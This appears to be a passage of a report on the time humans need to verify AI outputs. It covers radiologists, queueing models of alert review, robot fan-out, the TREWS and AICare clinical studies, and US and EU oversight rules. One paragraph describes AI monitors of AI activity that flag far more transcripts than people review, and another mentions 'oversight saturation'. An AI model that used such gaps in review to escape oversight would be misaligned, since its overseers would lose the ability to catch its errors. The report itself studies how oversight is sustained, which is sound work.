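Ignoring a draft can also mean missing something useful. The assistants said 3.9 percent of the drafts would have led them to give the answer a lower grade, and several recalled drafts that pointed out mistakes they had overlooked. Three experts compared pairs of finished comments without knowing which were AI-assisted, and they preferred the AI-assisted comment in 65 of 105 pairs and the other in 4. But the comparison didn't measure whether the assistants became better or worse at catching errors in the drafts.

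*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Cummings-Koether, 2026) also suggests that heavier use needn't bring better checking. Over three survey rounds, respondents used AI more often, but problems with verifying its answers became more pronounced. Each round had only 21 to 36 respondents, and a change in who answered could account for some of the difference. The survey results don't include checking times.

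### Learning where the AI goes wrong

Experienced users describe a way familiarity could make checking more efficient. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports what 11 radiologists in Thailand said about AI systems that mark possible abnormalities on chest X-rays. They had all used such systems for four years, and they read about 31 chest X-rays a day.

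Several radiologists described the same routine. They form their own opinion of the X-ray before looking at what the AI has marked, then go back to the image wherever the two disagree. Over time they have also learned which of the AI's findings to doubt. For example, it may mistake a nipple shadow, a bone or a heart monitor lead for disease. One radiologist said of the places where it often errs, "those areas or findings we recheck more carefully". The radiologists move more quickly through the kinds of case the AI handles well.

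For example, suppose an AI report has ten sections, each takes a minute to check, and checking a section always finds any faults in it. If 70 percent of the faults occur in two of the sections, a doctor who knows which two can catch 70 percent of the faults in two minutes. A doctor who picks sections at random would catch, on average, 20 percent in the same time and would need seven minutes to catch 70 percent.

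That knowledge saves time only if the doctor skips or skims the other sections. If she checks all ten because she is responsible for the whole report, she still takes ten minutes. If she skips the others, she misses the 30 percent of faults that occur there, and she may miss many more after an update that changes where the AI goes wrong. The radiologists partly avoid this problem because they look at the whole image before they see the AI's marks.

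Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong relied on interviews and didn't time anyone. The radiologists may remember the AI's striking mistakes better than its common ones, or spend less time on rechecking than they think. Researchers could test the radiologists' account by using an eye tracker to record how long each one looks at the kinds of mark that are usually wrong and the kinds that are usually right, in their first month with a system and again a year later. Radiologists who have learned the system's weaknesses should spend a larger share of their time on the doubtful marks after a year. Researchers could also plant errors in both kinds of mark to see whether radiologists had started to miss mistakes in the kinds they had come to trust.

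### What each study timed

The table lists the main studies of users over time and whether they measured the detection rate.

| Study | Duration | What it timed | Direction | Detection measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tai-Seale and colleagues | Up to six weeks with drafts | Reading a patient's message and the draft | Up when drafts arrived, then flat | No |
| Becker and colleagues | First 50 hours with Cursor | Whole programming tasks | No clear change | No |
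| Ivashchuk and Hovornyan | Six months | Whole treatment decisions, by questionnaire | Down | No |
| Yao and colleagues | One two-hour session | Revising an email | Down, while the system adapted | No, users rated their own emails |
| Patterson and colleagues | One month per resident | Editing a clinical note | No trend reported | No, residents graded the drafts |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | One semester | Reading drafts and writing feedback | Down, but equally without drafts | No, experts compared finished feedback |
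| Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong | Four years, from memory | Nothing | Unknown | No |

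## How checking time becomes waiting time when alerts queue

An alert that takes a nurse four minutes to check often waits much longer than that for a decision, because she is still busy with earlier ones. Suppose one nurse checks all the alerts on a ward, on average 12 an hour, at four minutes each. If alerts arrived exactly five minutes apart and every check took exactly four, she would finish each one with a minute to spare. But alerts arrive irregularly. Three may come within five minutes, followed by nothing for a quarter of an hour, and she can't use the quiet time to check alerts that haven't arrived yet.

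### The simplest queue model

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes her situation with two rates. The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of alerts that arrive per minute, here 12/60 = 0.2. The service rate, μ, is the number she could check per minute if she always had alerts to check. It equals 1 divided by her average checking time, so at four minutes per alert, μ is 0.25. Utilisation, the share of her available time that arriving alerts take up, is λ/μ, or 80 percent.

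The simplest model, known as M/M/1, makes four assumptions:

- Alerts arrive at random, so the chance of one in the next minute is always the same.
- Checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few very long ones.
- There is one reviewer.
- She takes alerts in the order they arrive, and checks all of them.

In *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler (2025) apply this model to a remote pilot who makes the radio calls for several air taxis. Each aircraft needs a call at fixed points on its route, but Saephan and Sadler argue that the combined calls from many aircraft arrive more or less at random. The same could be true of alerts from many patients.

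As long as λ is smaller than μ, the long-run results are

mean time from alert to decision = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

share of alerts that take longer than t minutes = e^(−(μ − λ) × t).

With four-minute checks, the mean is 1/0.05, or 20 minutes, and the nurse spends only four of those on the alert itself.

| Average checking time | Utilisation | Mean wait before checking | Mean time from alert to decision | Alerts taking over 15 min |
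|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 80% | 16 min | 20 min | 47% |
| 3 min | 60% | 4.5 min | 7.5 min | 13.5% |
| 2 min | 40% | 1.3 min | 3.3 min | 1.1% |

At five minutes per check, the alerts would fill all her time and the queue would grow without limit. At 80 percent utilisation, a queue that starts empty takes several hours to approach the 20-minute average, so delays early in a shift would be shorter than the table shows.

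### Small savings near saturation

Cutting the average check from four minutes to three brings decisions 12.5 minutes sooner, but cutting it from three to two gains only another 4.2. In this model, each second saved per check shortens the time to a decision by 1/(1 − utilisation)² seconds, which is 25 seconds at 80 percent utilisation and less than three at 40 percent. If a better screen saved the nurse who averages four minutes per check 24 seconds per alert, her average time to a decision would fall from 20 minutes to under 13. If she instead needed 30 seconds more per alert, it would rise to 45 minutes.

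People may also work less well when they are this busy. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse above 70 percent utilisation. Saephan and Sadler cite research that also found a decline below 40 percent. These figures come from people supervising vehicles, so they are only a rough guide for a ward, but the nurse who takes four minutes is well above 70 percent.

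### Uneven checking times

Checking times may vary more or less than the exponential distribution implies. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula that works for any distribution:

mean wait = utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation) × (1 + c²) ÷ 2 × mean checking time,

where c² is the variance of the checking times divided by the square of their mean. For the exponential distribution, c² is 1. If every check took exactly four minutes, c² would be 0 and the mean wait would halve, from 16 minutes to 8. If nine checks in ten took one minute and the tenth took 31, as in the earlier example of a doctor checking notes, the mean would still be four minutes but the wait would be about 48. A ward might therefore gain more by finding out why a few checks take half an hour than by speeding up the rest.

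AI can make task times more uneven, which can lengthen waits even when the average task takes less work. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, a person spends half an hour reviewing each output, but 15 percent of outputs contain an error that the reviewer misses and that takes a long time to repair later. Human work then averages 51 minutes per task, nine fewer than by hand. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it, so the average task is finished no sooner. They chose these numbers for illustration, but the example shows why reporting average time saved isn't enough.

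### New reviewers and new models

Suppose practice cuts a nurse's average check from four minutes to two. At that speed, about one alert in 90 takes more than 15 minutes to clear, including its wait in the queue. If she leaves and her replacement averages four minutes per check, nearly half of alerts will take that long.

If a ward wants 95 percent of alerts decided within 15 minutes, a nurse who needs two minutes per check can take 18 alerts an hour. One who needs three minutes can take 8, and a newcomer who needs four can take only 3. Here, doubling the checking time cuts the number of alerts a nurse can handle to a sixth. A ward that wants to meet its target all year therefore has to staff for unfamiliar users. *The potential of patient-based nurse staffing*, a case study in neonatal intensive care, similarly recommends judging the benefit of an extra nurse by how much sooner care arrives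 rather than by average workload.

The extra cover might not be needed for long. If checking times follow the practice formula, a newcomer who sees 12 alerts an hour could gain most of her speed in her first shift. But she may take much longer to learn which mistakes the AI makes, and a nurse who does this job once a month may never become familiar with it.

A change of model can be harder to manage than a change of staff because it slows everyone down on the same day. It may also produce more alerts. If checks go from two minutes to three and alerts from 12 an hour to 16, the mean time to a decision rises from 3.3 minutes to 15. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) examines a related problem, in which an AI system becomes less reliable over time and more of its outputs need human review. It proves that if cases arrive too fast and reliability falls too far, no rule for choosing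 what to review can both keep the system safe and stop the queue from growing endlessly. A hospital could reduce the risk by introducing a new model on one ward at a time.

### Urgent alerts, bursts and interruptions

A nurse would normally check urgent alerts first. If a quarter of the alerts are urgent and she always checks those next, without interrupting a check she has already started, they take 8 minutes on average instead of 20, and the others take 24. This works only if the system labels urgency correctly, since a serious alert labeled non-urgent now waits longer.

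In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several AI agents that send questions to one person and can do other work or search for the answer while they wait. They show that the best question to answer first depends on all the waiting questions, so scoring each one separately doesn't always give the best order. An agent that finds the answer itself can withdraw its question. A monitoring system could similarly repeat a doubtful reading and cancel the alert before the nurse gets to it.

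Delays are longer when alerts arrive in bursts. If a network fault set off five alerts at once and each took four minutes to check, the last decision would come after 20 minutes, even with no earlier alerts waiting. If the ward's 12 alerts an hour always came in pairs, the mean time to a decision would be 30 minutes instead of 20. Interruptions also add a lot of delay when the nurse has little spare time. If short interruptions take up six minutes of the nurse's hour, the mean rises from 20 minutes to 40.

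A second reviewer reduces delays more than one might expect. If two nurses shared the 12 alerts and needed four minutes for each, they would decide on an alert an average of 4.8 minutes after it arrived, and only about 4 percent of alerts would take more than 15 minutes. Sharing also helps when the workload per nurse stays the same. If two wards with one nurse each combined their queues, the average time to a decision would fall from 20 minutes to 11.

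*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, uses this version of the model for actions that need human approval. It compares the expected wait with the time in which an action can still be undone, and the system refuses the action if nobody decides in time. In one example, purchase orders of €50,000 or more wait up to ten minutes for a manager. With 12 orders an hour and three minutes per check, the mean wait is only 4.5 minutes, but 26 percent of orders would take more than ten minutes to decide if none left the queue early. Refusing by default is unsafe for medical alerts because the patient may really be deteriorating, so an unanswered alert should go to someone else.

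### Reviewers who check less under pressure

So far, the nurse has checked at the same speed however many alerts were waiting, but real reviewers may hurry when the queue is longer. In the data that Saephan and Sadler used, pilots' radio calls averaged 14.6 seconds with four aircraft and 13.6 seconds with twelve. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people short of time put finishing a task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output.

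Bartolucci and Vivo show that checking less can be a rational response to a queue. Their reviewer weighs the cost of checking against the cost of missed errors, much like the worker in Lijo's search model. But each minute she spends on one output also delays everything behind it, so her time becomes more expensive as the queue gets busier. She should pass an output unchecked if its chance of containing an error is below

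cost of a unit of reviewer time ÷ (verification skill × cost of an escaped error),

where verification skill is the rate at which checking removes the remaining risk. In one of their examples, risky outputs become more common, which means more checking and a busier queue. The threshold rises from 11 to 33 percent, so the reviewer now passes outputs with a one-in-four chance of error without checking them.

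If the nurse on the ward hurried and cut her checks from four minutes to three, the mean time to a decision would fall from 20 minutes to 7.5. But if she needs two minutes on average to find a fault that is present, the search formula implies that her detection rate would fall from about 86 to 78 percent, and she would miss over 50 percent more faults. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this kind of overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed long before anything fails. To notice it, a hospital would have to plant errors during busy hours as well as quiet ones.

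### How many machines one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a measure for a similar problem. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as an estimate of how many robots one person can operate at once. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction effort, which is roughly the time the person has to spend on it before leaving it again:

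fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) ÷ interaction effort.

Suppose the ward has 20 patients and each one's monitoring system raises an alert every 100 minutes on average, which makes 12 alerts an hour. If the nurse takes four minutes to check each alert, fan-out is 100/4, or 25 patients. That is a ceiling and not a sensible staffing level, because 25 patients would take up all her time (100 percent utilisation). Even with 20 patients, the average decision comes 20 minutes after the alert.

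Cummings and Mitchell lower this ceiling by adding waiting time to interaction time. They count both the time a machine waits in the queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. An average wait of four minutes would reduce the ward estimate from 25 patients to 13. In a simulation where each person supervised four military drones, including these waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mostly because of the time before operators noticed a problem. Even when the drones were highly automated and operators only had to handle exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36 percent.

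*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) finds that the two most common formulas still overestimate fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle. It separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can, and finds that fan-out falls further below its maximum as that gap grows. A person will come back to a machine too late if she over-trusts it, or interrupt her other work needlessly if she distrusts it.

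Fan-out also applies to AI coding agents, but unlike on the ward, the queue can't exceed the number of agents, because an agent waiting for its programmer can't raise another request. Suppose an agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs four minutes of attention, on average, so that fan-out is four. If both times vary as in the simplest queue model, each of four agents would wait about four minutes for the programmer's attention, and together they would do the work of only 3.2 agents that never had to wait.

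Recent research on coding agents counts how many agents people run at once, but doesn't calculate fan-out. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who had run several agents, and eight said they usually ran three. In an experiment with 16 developers, people using a tool for planning and monitoring the agents' work completed 63 percent more tasks and could supervise about one more agent at peak. But the tool didn't significantly improve their sense of control. Long, Shi and colleagues conclude that making agents easier to monitor doesn't by itself make their work easier to verify.

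Some systems flag far more than people can check. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. At four minutes each, reviewing all 100,000 would take about 6,700 hours a week, the full working time of nearly 170 people. Short waiting times for the 50 would not reflect the rest, which never reach a human reviewer.

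## AI assistance in clinical monitoring

Monitoring staff can't leave most alerts unread, because any one of them may concern a patient who is deteriorating. Staff have to notice the alert, finish what they are doing, check the alert and start treatment within the clinical window, which is the time after an alert during which treatment still provides most of its benefit.

### What monitoring staff check

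The table lists common outputs of AI monitoring systems. The times are rough, and a patient's condition can shorten any of them.

| Output | Evidence for or against it | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Early-warning score | Repeated vital signs, recent drugs, the patient's appearance | Minutes to hours, depending on the score |
| Sepsis alert | Signs of infection, blood pressure, blood tests | One to three hours |
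| Heart-rhythm flag | Pulse, consciousness, electrode contact, the heart trace | Minutes if there is no pulse, often hours otherwise |
| Brain-wave flag | Visible movements, a specialist's reading of the trace | About five minutes for a continuing convulsion |
| Remote-patient reading | A repeat measurement, a call to the patient | Minutes for very low blood sugar, days for slow fluid build-up |
| Written summary of trends | The charts and test results behind it | Until the next decision that relies on it |

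A heart-rhythm flag is often quick to check. A loose electrode can produce what looks like a dangerous rhythm on the screen, but if the patient is awake and talking, the nurse knows they have a pulse. Brain-wave flags are harder to check because some seizures cause no visible movement. The nurse may then need a specialist to read the trace, and at night the specialist may be at home.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood cultures can identify the infection but usually take a day or more. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* cites international guidelines that recommended antibiotics within one hour of recognising sepsis (2018) and within three hours for adults with possible sepsis (2021). Doctors therefore have to judge a sepsis alert on symptoms, vital signs and quick blood tests. Each hour of delay raises mortality by about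 8 percent, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*.

An AI-written summary has no set deadline for checking, but a misleading one can delay urgent care. If it describes a patient as stable overnight and leaves out a slow fall in blood pressure, the nurse may put off a visit that the patient needs now.

### TREWS at five hospitals

The best field evidence comes from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which uses machine learning to look for sepsis in patients' health records. *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covers its use at five Johns Hopkins hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. TREWS flagged 31,591 (6.7 percent) of the 469,419 patient stays it screened. If all five hospitals used it throughout, each averaged about nine flagged patients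 a day.

When TREWS raised an alert, a physician or other senior clinician could open it, look at the analysis and record whether the patient had sepsis. The table shows how long this took.

| Evaluation | Alerts | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 16,768 | 53% |
| After 1 to 3 hours | 6,214 | 20% |
| After more than 3 hours | 5,261 | 17% |
| None recorded | 3,348 | 11% |

The median dwell time, or how long an alert stayed open, was therefore a little under an hour. The study didn't measure checking time. If a check takes a few minutes, most of that hour was spent waiting for someone to see the alert or finish other work. Dwell time can also overstate the delay to the patient, because a doctor may examine and treat the patient before recording anything.

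Clinicians confirmed 38 percent of the alerts they evaluated. Henry and colleagues later applied a standard definition of sepsis to the records, and only about a quarter of the flagged patients met it. Clinicians confirmed 71 percent of the alerts they evaluated on patients with sepsis, and the published counts imply that they confirmed about 25 percent of those on patients without it.

The definition is an imperfect standard. Early antibiotics may have kept some patients from meeting it, and a clinician who rejected an alert at noon may have been right at the time, even if the patient had sepsis by evening. TREWS never flagged 1,772 of the 9,805 patients with sepsis, so clinicians had no alert to check for them. Clinicians confirmed an alert for 55 percent of all patients with sepsis.

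Among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95 percent confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when clinicians dismissed it or didn't evaluate it. This figure is adjusted for differences between patients. Confirming an alert may not itself save 1.85 hours, because a doctor who already suspects sepsis will tend both to confirm the alert and to order antibiotics quickly.

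The same problem affects the evidence on deaths. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, describes a TREWS study of over 590,000 patient stays in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on alerts within three hours than when nobody addressed them in that time. Staff may have left those alerts unaddressed for reasons related to the patient's chances of survival.

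Other alert systems have had mixed results. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 studies, found a 19 percent lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts (interval 9 to 29 percent). But in the Ramathibodi study, when researchers compared similar patients, screening with an early-warning score did not increase the share who got antibiotics within an hour and had no apparent effect on deaths. Screening did bring patients to intensive care sooner.

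### Alarm fatigue and repeated exposure

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, after many alarms that didn't matter. A common example is how staff respond to the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used competitor to TREWS. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 percent of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to fatigue and workload as well as the model's failings.

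False alerts increase the time staff spend checking for each real case they find. In an independent evaluation that the intensive care review cites, only 12 percent of the Epic model's alerts were correct. At four minutes per check, staff would spend 33 minutes checking for every patient who really had sepsis. About a quarter of the patients TREWS flagged had sepsis, so staff would spend about 16 minutes per real case. This comparison is rough because the two evaluations used different hospitals and methods.

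In the TREWS data, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert on time if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours. But those who had recently evaluated an alert were 22 percent more likely to evaluate the next one within three hours (interval 19 to 26 percent), and less likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis. A heavy alert load seems to discourage responses even where experience with the system encourages them.

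It is less clear whether that experience made clinicians better at checking. People who like the tool will have used it recently and will use it again, so the link may reflect their attitude rather than anything they learned. The analysis of dismissals also covered only patients with sepsis, so it doesn't show whether recent users confirmed more false alerts too.

Clinicians were more likely to dismiss true alerts between 3 p.m. and 7 a.m. than during the day shift. Henry and colleagues suggest that on busy evenings, dismissing an alert may seem quicker than evaluating it and completing the paperwork. Clinicians were also more likely to wrongly dismiss alerts for patients without the usual symptoms, who could benefit most from a second opinion.

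The way an alert is delivered may affect how quickly people acknowledge it, though the evidence is thin. In *Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, a small 2016 trial that ended early, clinicians typically took 169 minutes to acknowledge alerts in the health record and 102 minutes for those sent by pager. The difference could easily be due to chance. Only about 60 percent of acknowledgements came before the clinician had completed the recommended treatment steps, so many clinicians had already acted by the time they acknowledged the alert.

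### How clinicians check a sepsis alert

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed hospital. The clinicians valued looking at the patient most, and one emergency physician said the system "can't help you with what it can't see".

TREWS could show which measurements had contributed most to an alert, but clinicians had little time to look into this. Most didn't know how the system worked, and they didn't think that knowing how it had reached a particular result would change their decision. They came to trust it by watching how it performed with different patients, and through colleagues' recommendations and published studies. An explanation screen may therefore do little to speed up checking in an emergency department.

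The developers also made the alerts easier to check. After feedback from clinicians, they had TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert. The alerts came somewhat later, but a doctor could confirm them at the bedside. When a model predicts sepsis six hours before any symptom appears, staff have a long time to act but almost nothing to check the prediction against. The interviewed clinicians said that trial results might persuade them to act on such an alert, as might dismissing one and later seeing the patient develop sepsis.

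### The AICare study

AICare is an AI system that helps clinicians judge a patient's risk from months or years of test results. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested it with 16 clinicians at three hospital sites in China. Thirteen worked in nephrology and predicted whether a dialysis patient would die within a year. The other three worked in obstetrics and judged the risk of premature birth in women carrying more than one baby.

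The system plots the patient's risk over time and lists the measurements that contributed most to it. Clicking a measurement adds its history to the chart. A language model writes a short assessment with advice, and another screen compares the patient with others.

After about ten minutes of training, each clinician assessed ten real past cases, five with AICare and five with a plain table of the same records. Some started with AICare and others with the table. The researchers deliberately included cases that AICare had got wrong. They had usable screen recordings for 12 clinicians and compared accuracy only for the eight at the regional hospital in Xuzhou.

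| | With AICare | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case, 9 seniors | 132 s | 114 s |
| Time per case, 3 juniors | 75 s | 111 s |
| Correct assessments, 5 seniors | 80% | 56% |
| Correct assessments, 3 juniors | 60% | 73% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. For all 12 clinicians together, the average time was 118 seconds with AICare and 113 without.

In the recordings, seniors pointed to individual moments on the risk curve 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 for juniors. They moved between the patient's history and current state 1.7 times, compared with 0.4, and paged through the list of risk factors about twice as often. Zhu and colleagues call the seniors' approach "adversarial verification" because they treated the prediction as a claim to test against the data. Juniors used the system more as a "cognitive scaffold", a ready-made structure for their own analysis.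 One resident said he looked at the overall risk curve first to judge the patient's risk for the coming year.

The seniors' extra 18 seconds would then be checking time, and the juniors would have been 36 seconds faster partly because they checked less. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, but the sample is too small to support it. Three juniors got 9 of 15 cases right with AICare and 11 of 15 without it. AICare itself was right on 80 percent of the Xuzhou cases, so juniors who just copied it would probably have scored higher than the 60 percent these juniors scored with it.

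Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having up to five years' experience, but only one of the eight Xuzhou participants fits that definition. The numbers would add up if the study classed two nurses with 11 to 15 years' experience as junior. In that case, the contrast between experts and novices may partly be one between doctors and nurses, whose jobs call for different kinds of checking.

Across all 16 clinicians, AICare reduced reported mental workload from 47 to 42 on a 100-point scale and raised confidence from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. Both changes were significant, although accuracy did not clearly improve. Clinicians sometimes had good reason to doubt AICare. Its written assessment flagged a digestive disease in one patient whose record showed none, and a chief physician said that doctors can't trust a conclusion that contradicts common sense. Another doctor said that AICare's emphasis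 on sodium and a hormone level had "opened up my thinking".

AICare predicts months or a year ahead, which leaves plenty of time for two minutes of checking. The study shows how people might examine a trend when they have time, but nobody was waiting for treatment and no other alerts were coming in.

### The clinical-window argument

Where time is short, one could argue that AI assistance is unsuitable altogether:

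1. An alert helps only if treatment starts within the clinical window.
2. Staff must check the alert before they treat the patient.
3. Waiting and checking together take longer than the window.
4. The alert therefore can't help, and checking it takes time from other patients.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is false in some cases. The first assumes that treatment works until the window closes and not at all afterwards. This is nearly true for cardiac arrest, but in sepsis the risk of death rises gradually, so giving antibiotics after four hours is still much better than giving them after eight.

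The second premise fails when a false alarm is cheap. If p is the chance that an alert is true, acting before checking is better on average when

p × harm from the delay > (1 − p) × harm from acting on a false alarm.

If a quarter of alerts are true, acting before checking is justified only when the harm from waiting is more than three times the harm from acting needlessly. If 12 percent are true, it must be more than seven times. Sending a nurse to a patient whose monitor shows no heartbeat easily meets this standard. Giving a first dose of antibiotics may or may not, since it can cause allergic reactions and encourages resistant bacteria. Giving a clot-dissolving drug for a suspected stroke usually does not, because it can cause fatal bleeding in the wrong patient.

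Staff can also check in two stages. Suppose the nurse in the earlier queue example can settle 60 percent of alerts with a one-minute look at the patient, and the rest then need the full four-minute check. Her average check falls to 2.6 minutes, and the average time to a decision falls from 20 minutes to about six. She can also call for help after the first minute if the patient looks ill. But a quick look could wrongly clear patients who don't yet look ill, like the patients without typical symptoms whose TREWS alerts clinicians tended to dismiss.

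Another option is to limit the AI to reordering work. If nurses will see every patient in the waiting room anyway, the system can move likely sepsis cases to the front without nurses having to approve each change. Emergency staff in the TREWS interviews already used alerts to decide whom to see next. A wrong ranking still does harm because moving one patient up makes others wait longer, so the hospital needs a maximum wait that applies whatever the system predicts.

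Finally, the argument leaves out how long staff would have taken without the alert. If they would have recognised sepsis after four hours, an alert that takes one hour to resolve brings treatment forward by three hours, even if it misses a one-hour target. The intensive care review reports that some models give 4 to 12 hours' warning before clinicians recognise sepsis. But a model's warning can depend on what clinicians already suspect. The Epic model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87 percent of cases overall, but in only 63 percent when it used data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 percent when it used data from before they ordered a blood culture. If an alert mostly reflects what the doctor already suspects, checking it wastes time, even if the check is quick.

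The argument is therefore strongest when there is little time to treat, treating a patient who doesn't need it is dangerous, and the evidence takes time to obtain. A brain-wave alert that calls for heavy sedation at 3 a.m., with no specialist in the building, could meet all three conditions. Most sepsis alerts don't meet all three. Their main problem is that staff often get to them late, and a faster check would only partly solve that.

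### What US and EU rules require

US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria. The last is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies these criteria in guidance dated 29 January 2026.

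The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion because a professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendation". It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently.

The FDA's reasoning resembles the clinical-window argument but leads to a different conclusion. Software that fails the criterion remains a medical device under FDA oversight rather than being banned, so the agency can examine its safety and effectiveness. The guidance is not legally binding.

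The FDA's examples cover much of clinical monitoring. The FDA treats software as a device if it raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke, or if it looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings or for low blood sugar in a glucose monitor's data. Software that detects abnormal rhythms in a heart trace is also a device, because analysing such signals fails the first criterion however much time there is to check the output. The time frame of a prediction can also determine whether the FDA intends to enforce device rules. It doesn't intend to enforce them against certain software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking and blood tests, but it does if the same software predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours.

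Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance still doesn't define "time critical", which the 2022 version also left undefined, so there is no threshold in minutes. The FDA classes a system that predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as supporting time-critical decisions, even though a clinician might have a day or more to check its output.

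Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. The article sets no minimum time for checking, but it would be hard to call oversight effective if staff regularly had to decide before they could look at the patient.

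Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the previous date for medical devices as 2 August 2027.

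The rules could change again before then. The same regulation lets the European Commission limit certain AI Act duties where product law already gives equal protection. In September 2026, Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that a separate reform of medical-device law could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

### A deployment test

A hospital can use a staged test to find out whether its own staff can check alerts in time, which it can't learn from either set of rules. Suppose it wants to introduce a sepsis system and expects nine alerts a day, about the average for the TREWS hospitals.

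1. **Run the system silently.** For eight weeks, the system records its alerts but staff don't see them and care continues as usual. This gives about 500 alerts. Specialists then review the records to find out how many were true and how long before or after each one staff had started treatment unaided. If most true alerts came after treatment had begun, the hospital can stop here.
2. **Set a limit on alert-to-decision time.** If antibiotics are due within three hours and take an hour to prepare and give, staff have two hours to decide. The hospital might require that they decide on 95 percent of alerts within that limit, and send any alert still open after one hour to a second person. TREWS would have failed such a test, since clinicians evaluated only 73 percent of alerts within three hours.
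3. **Use seeded cases in a simulation.** Staff judge past cases with true and false alerts mixed together, while ordinary work such as phone calls and other patients interrupts them. Planting false alerts on the real ward would take nurses away from patients who need them. The hospital should count both the false alerts that staff accept and the true ones they dismiss.
4. **Test every shift, with new and experienced staff.** Dismissals in the evening and at night need their own figures, because a good daytime average could hide them. New staff should include people who know the ward but not the system, and people who know neither.
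5. **Start on live patients and time each step.** The hospital records when the alert appeared, when someone opened it, when they reached the patient, when they decided and when treatment began. These times show whether delays come from checking or from waiting.
6. **Repeat the test after each model update.** The new version first runs silently beside the old one, so that specialists can see where their alerts differ. Staff then judge seeded cases that include the new version's typical mistakes, and the hospital times their live decisions again.

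The live stage needn't take long. If staff decide on all 59 randomly chosen alerts within the limit, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that they would meet the limit for at least 95 percent of such alerts. If one decision is late, the hospital needs a sample of 93 for the same confidence. Testing new and experienced staff separately by day and by night requires four samples, or 236 alerts if no decisions are late. At nine alerts a day, that takes just under four weeks if the alerts are evenly spread. The calculation treats alerts as independent, but one bad night can delay several decisions, so the test should cover many shifts.
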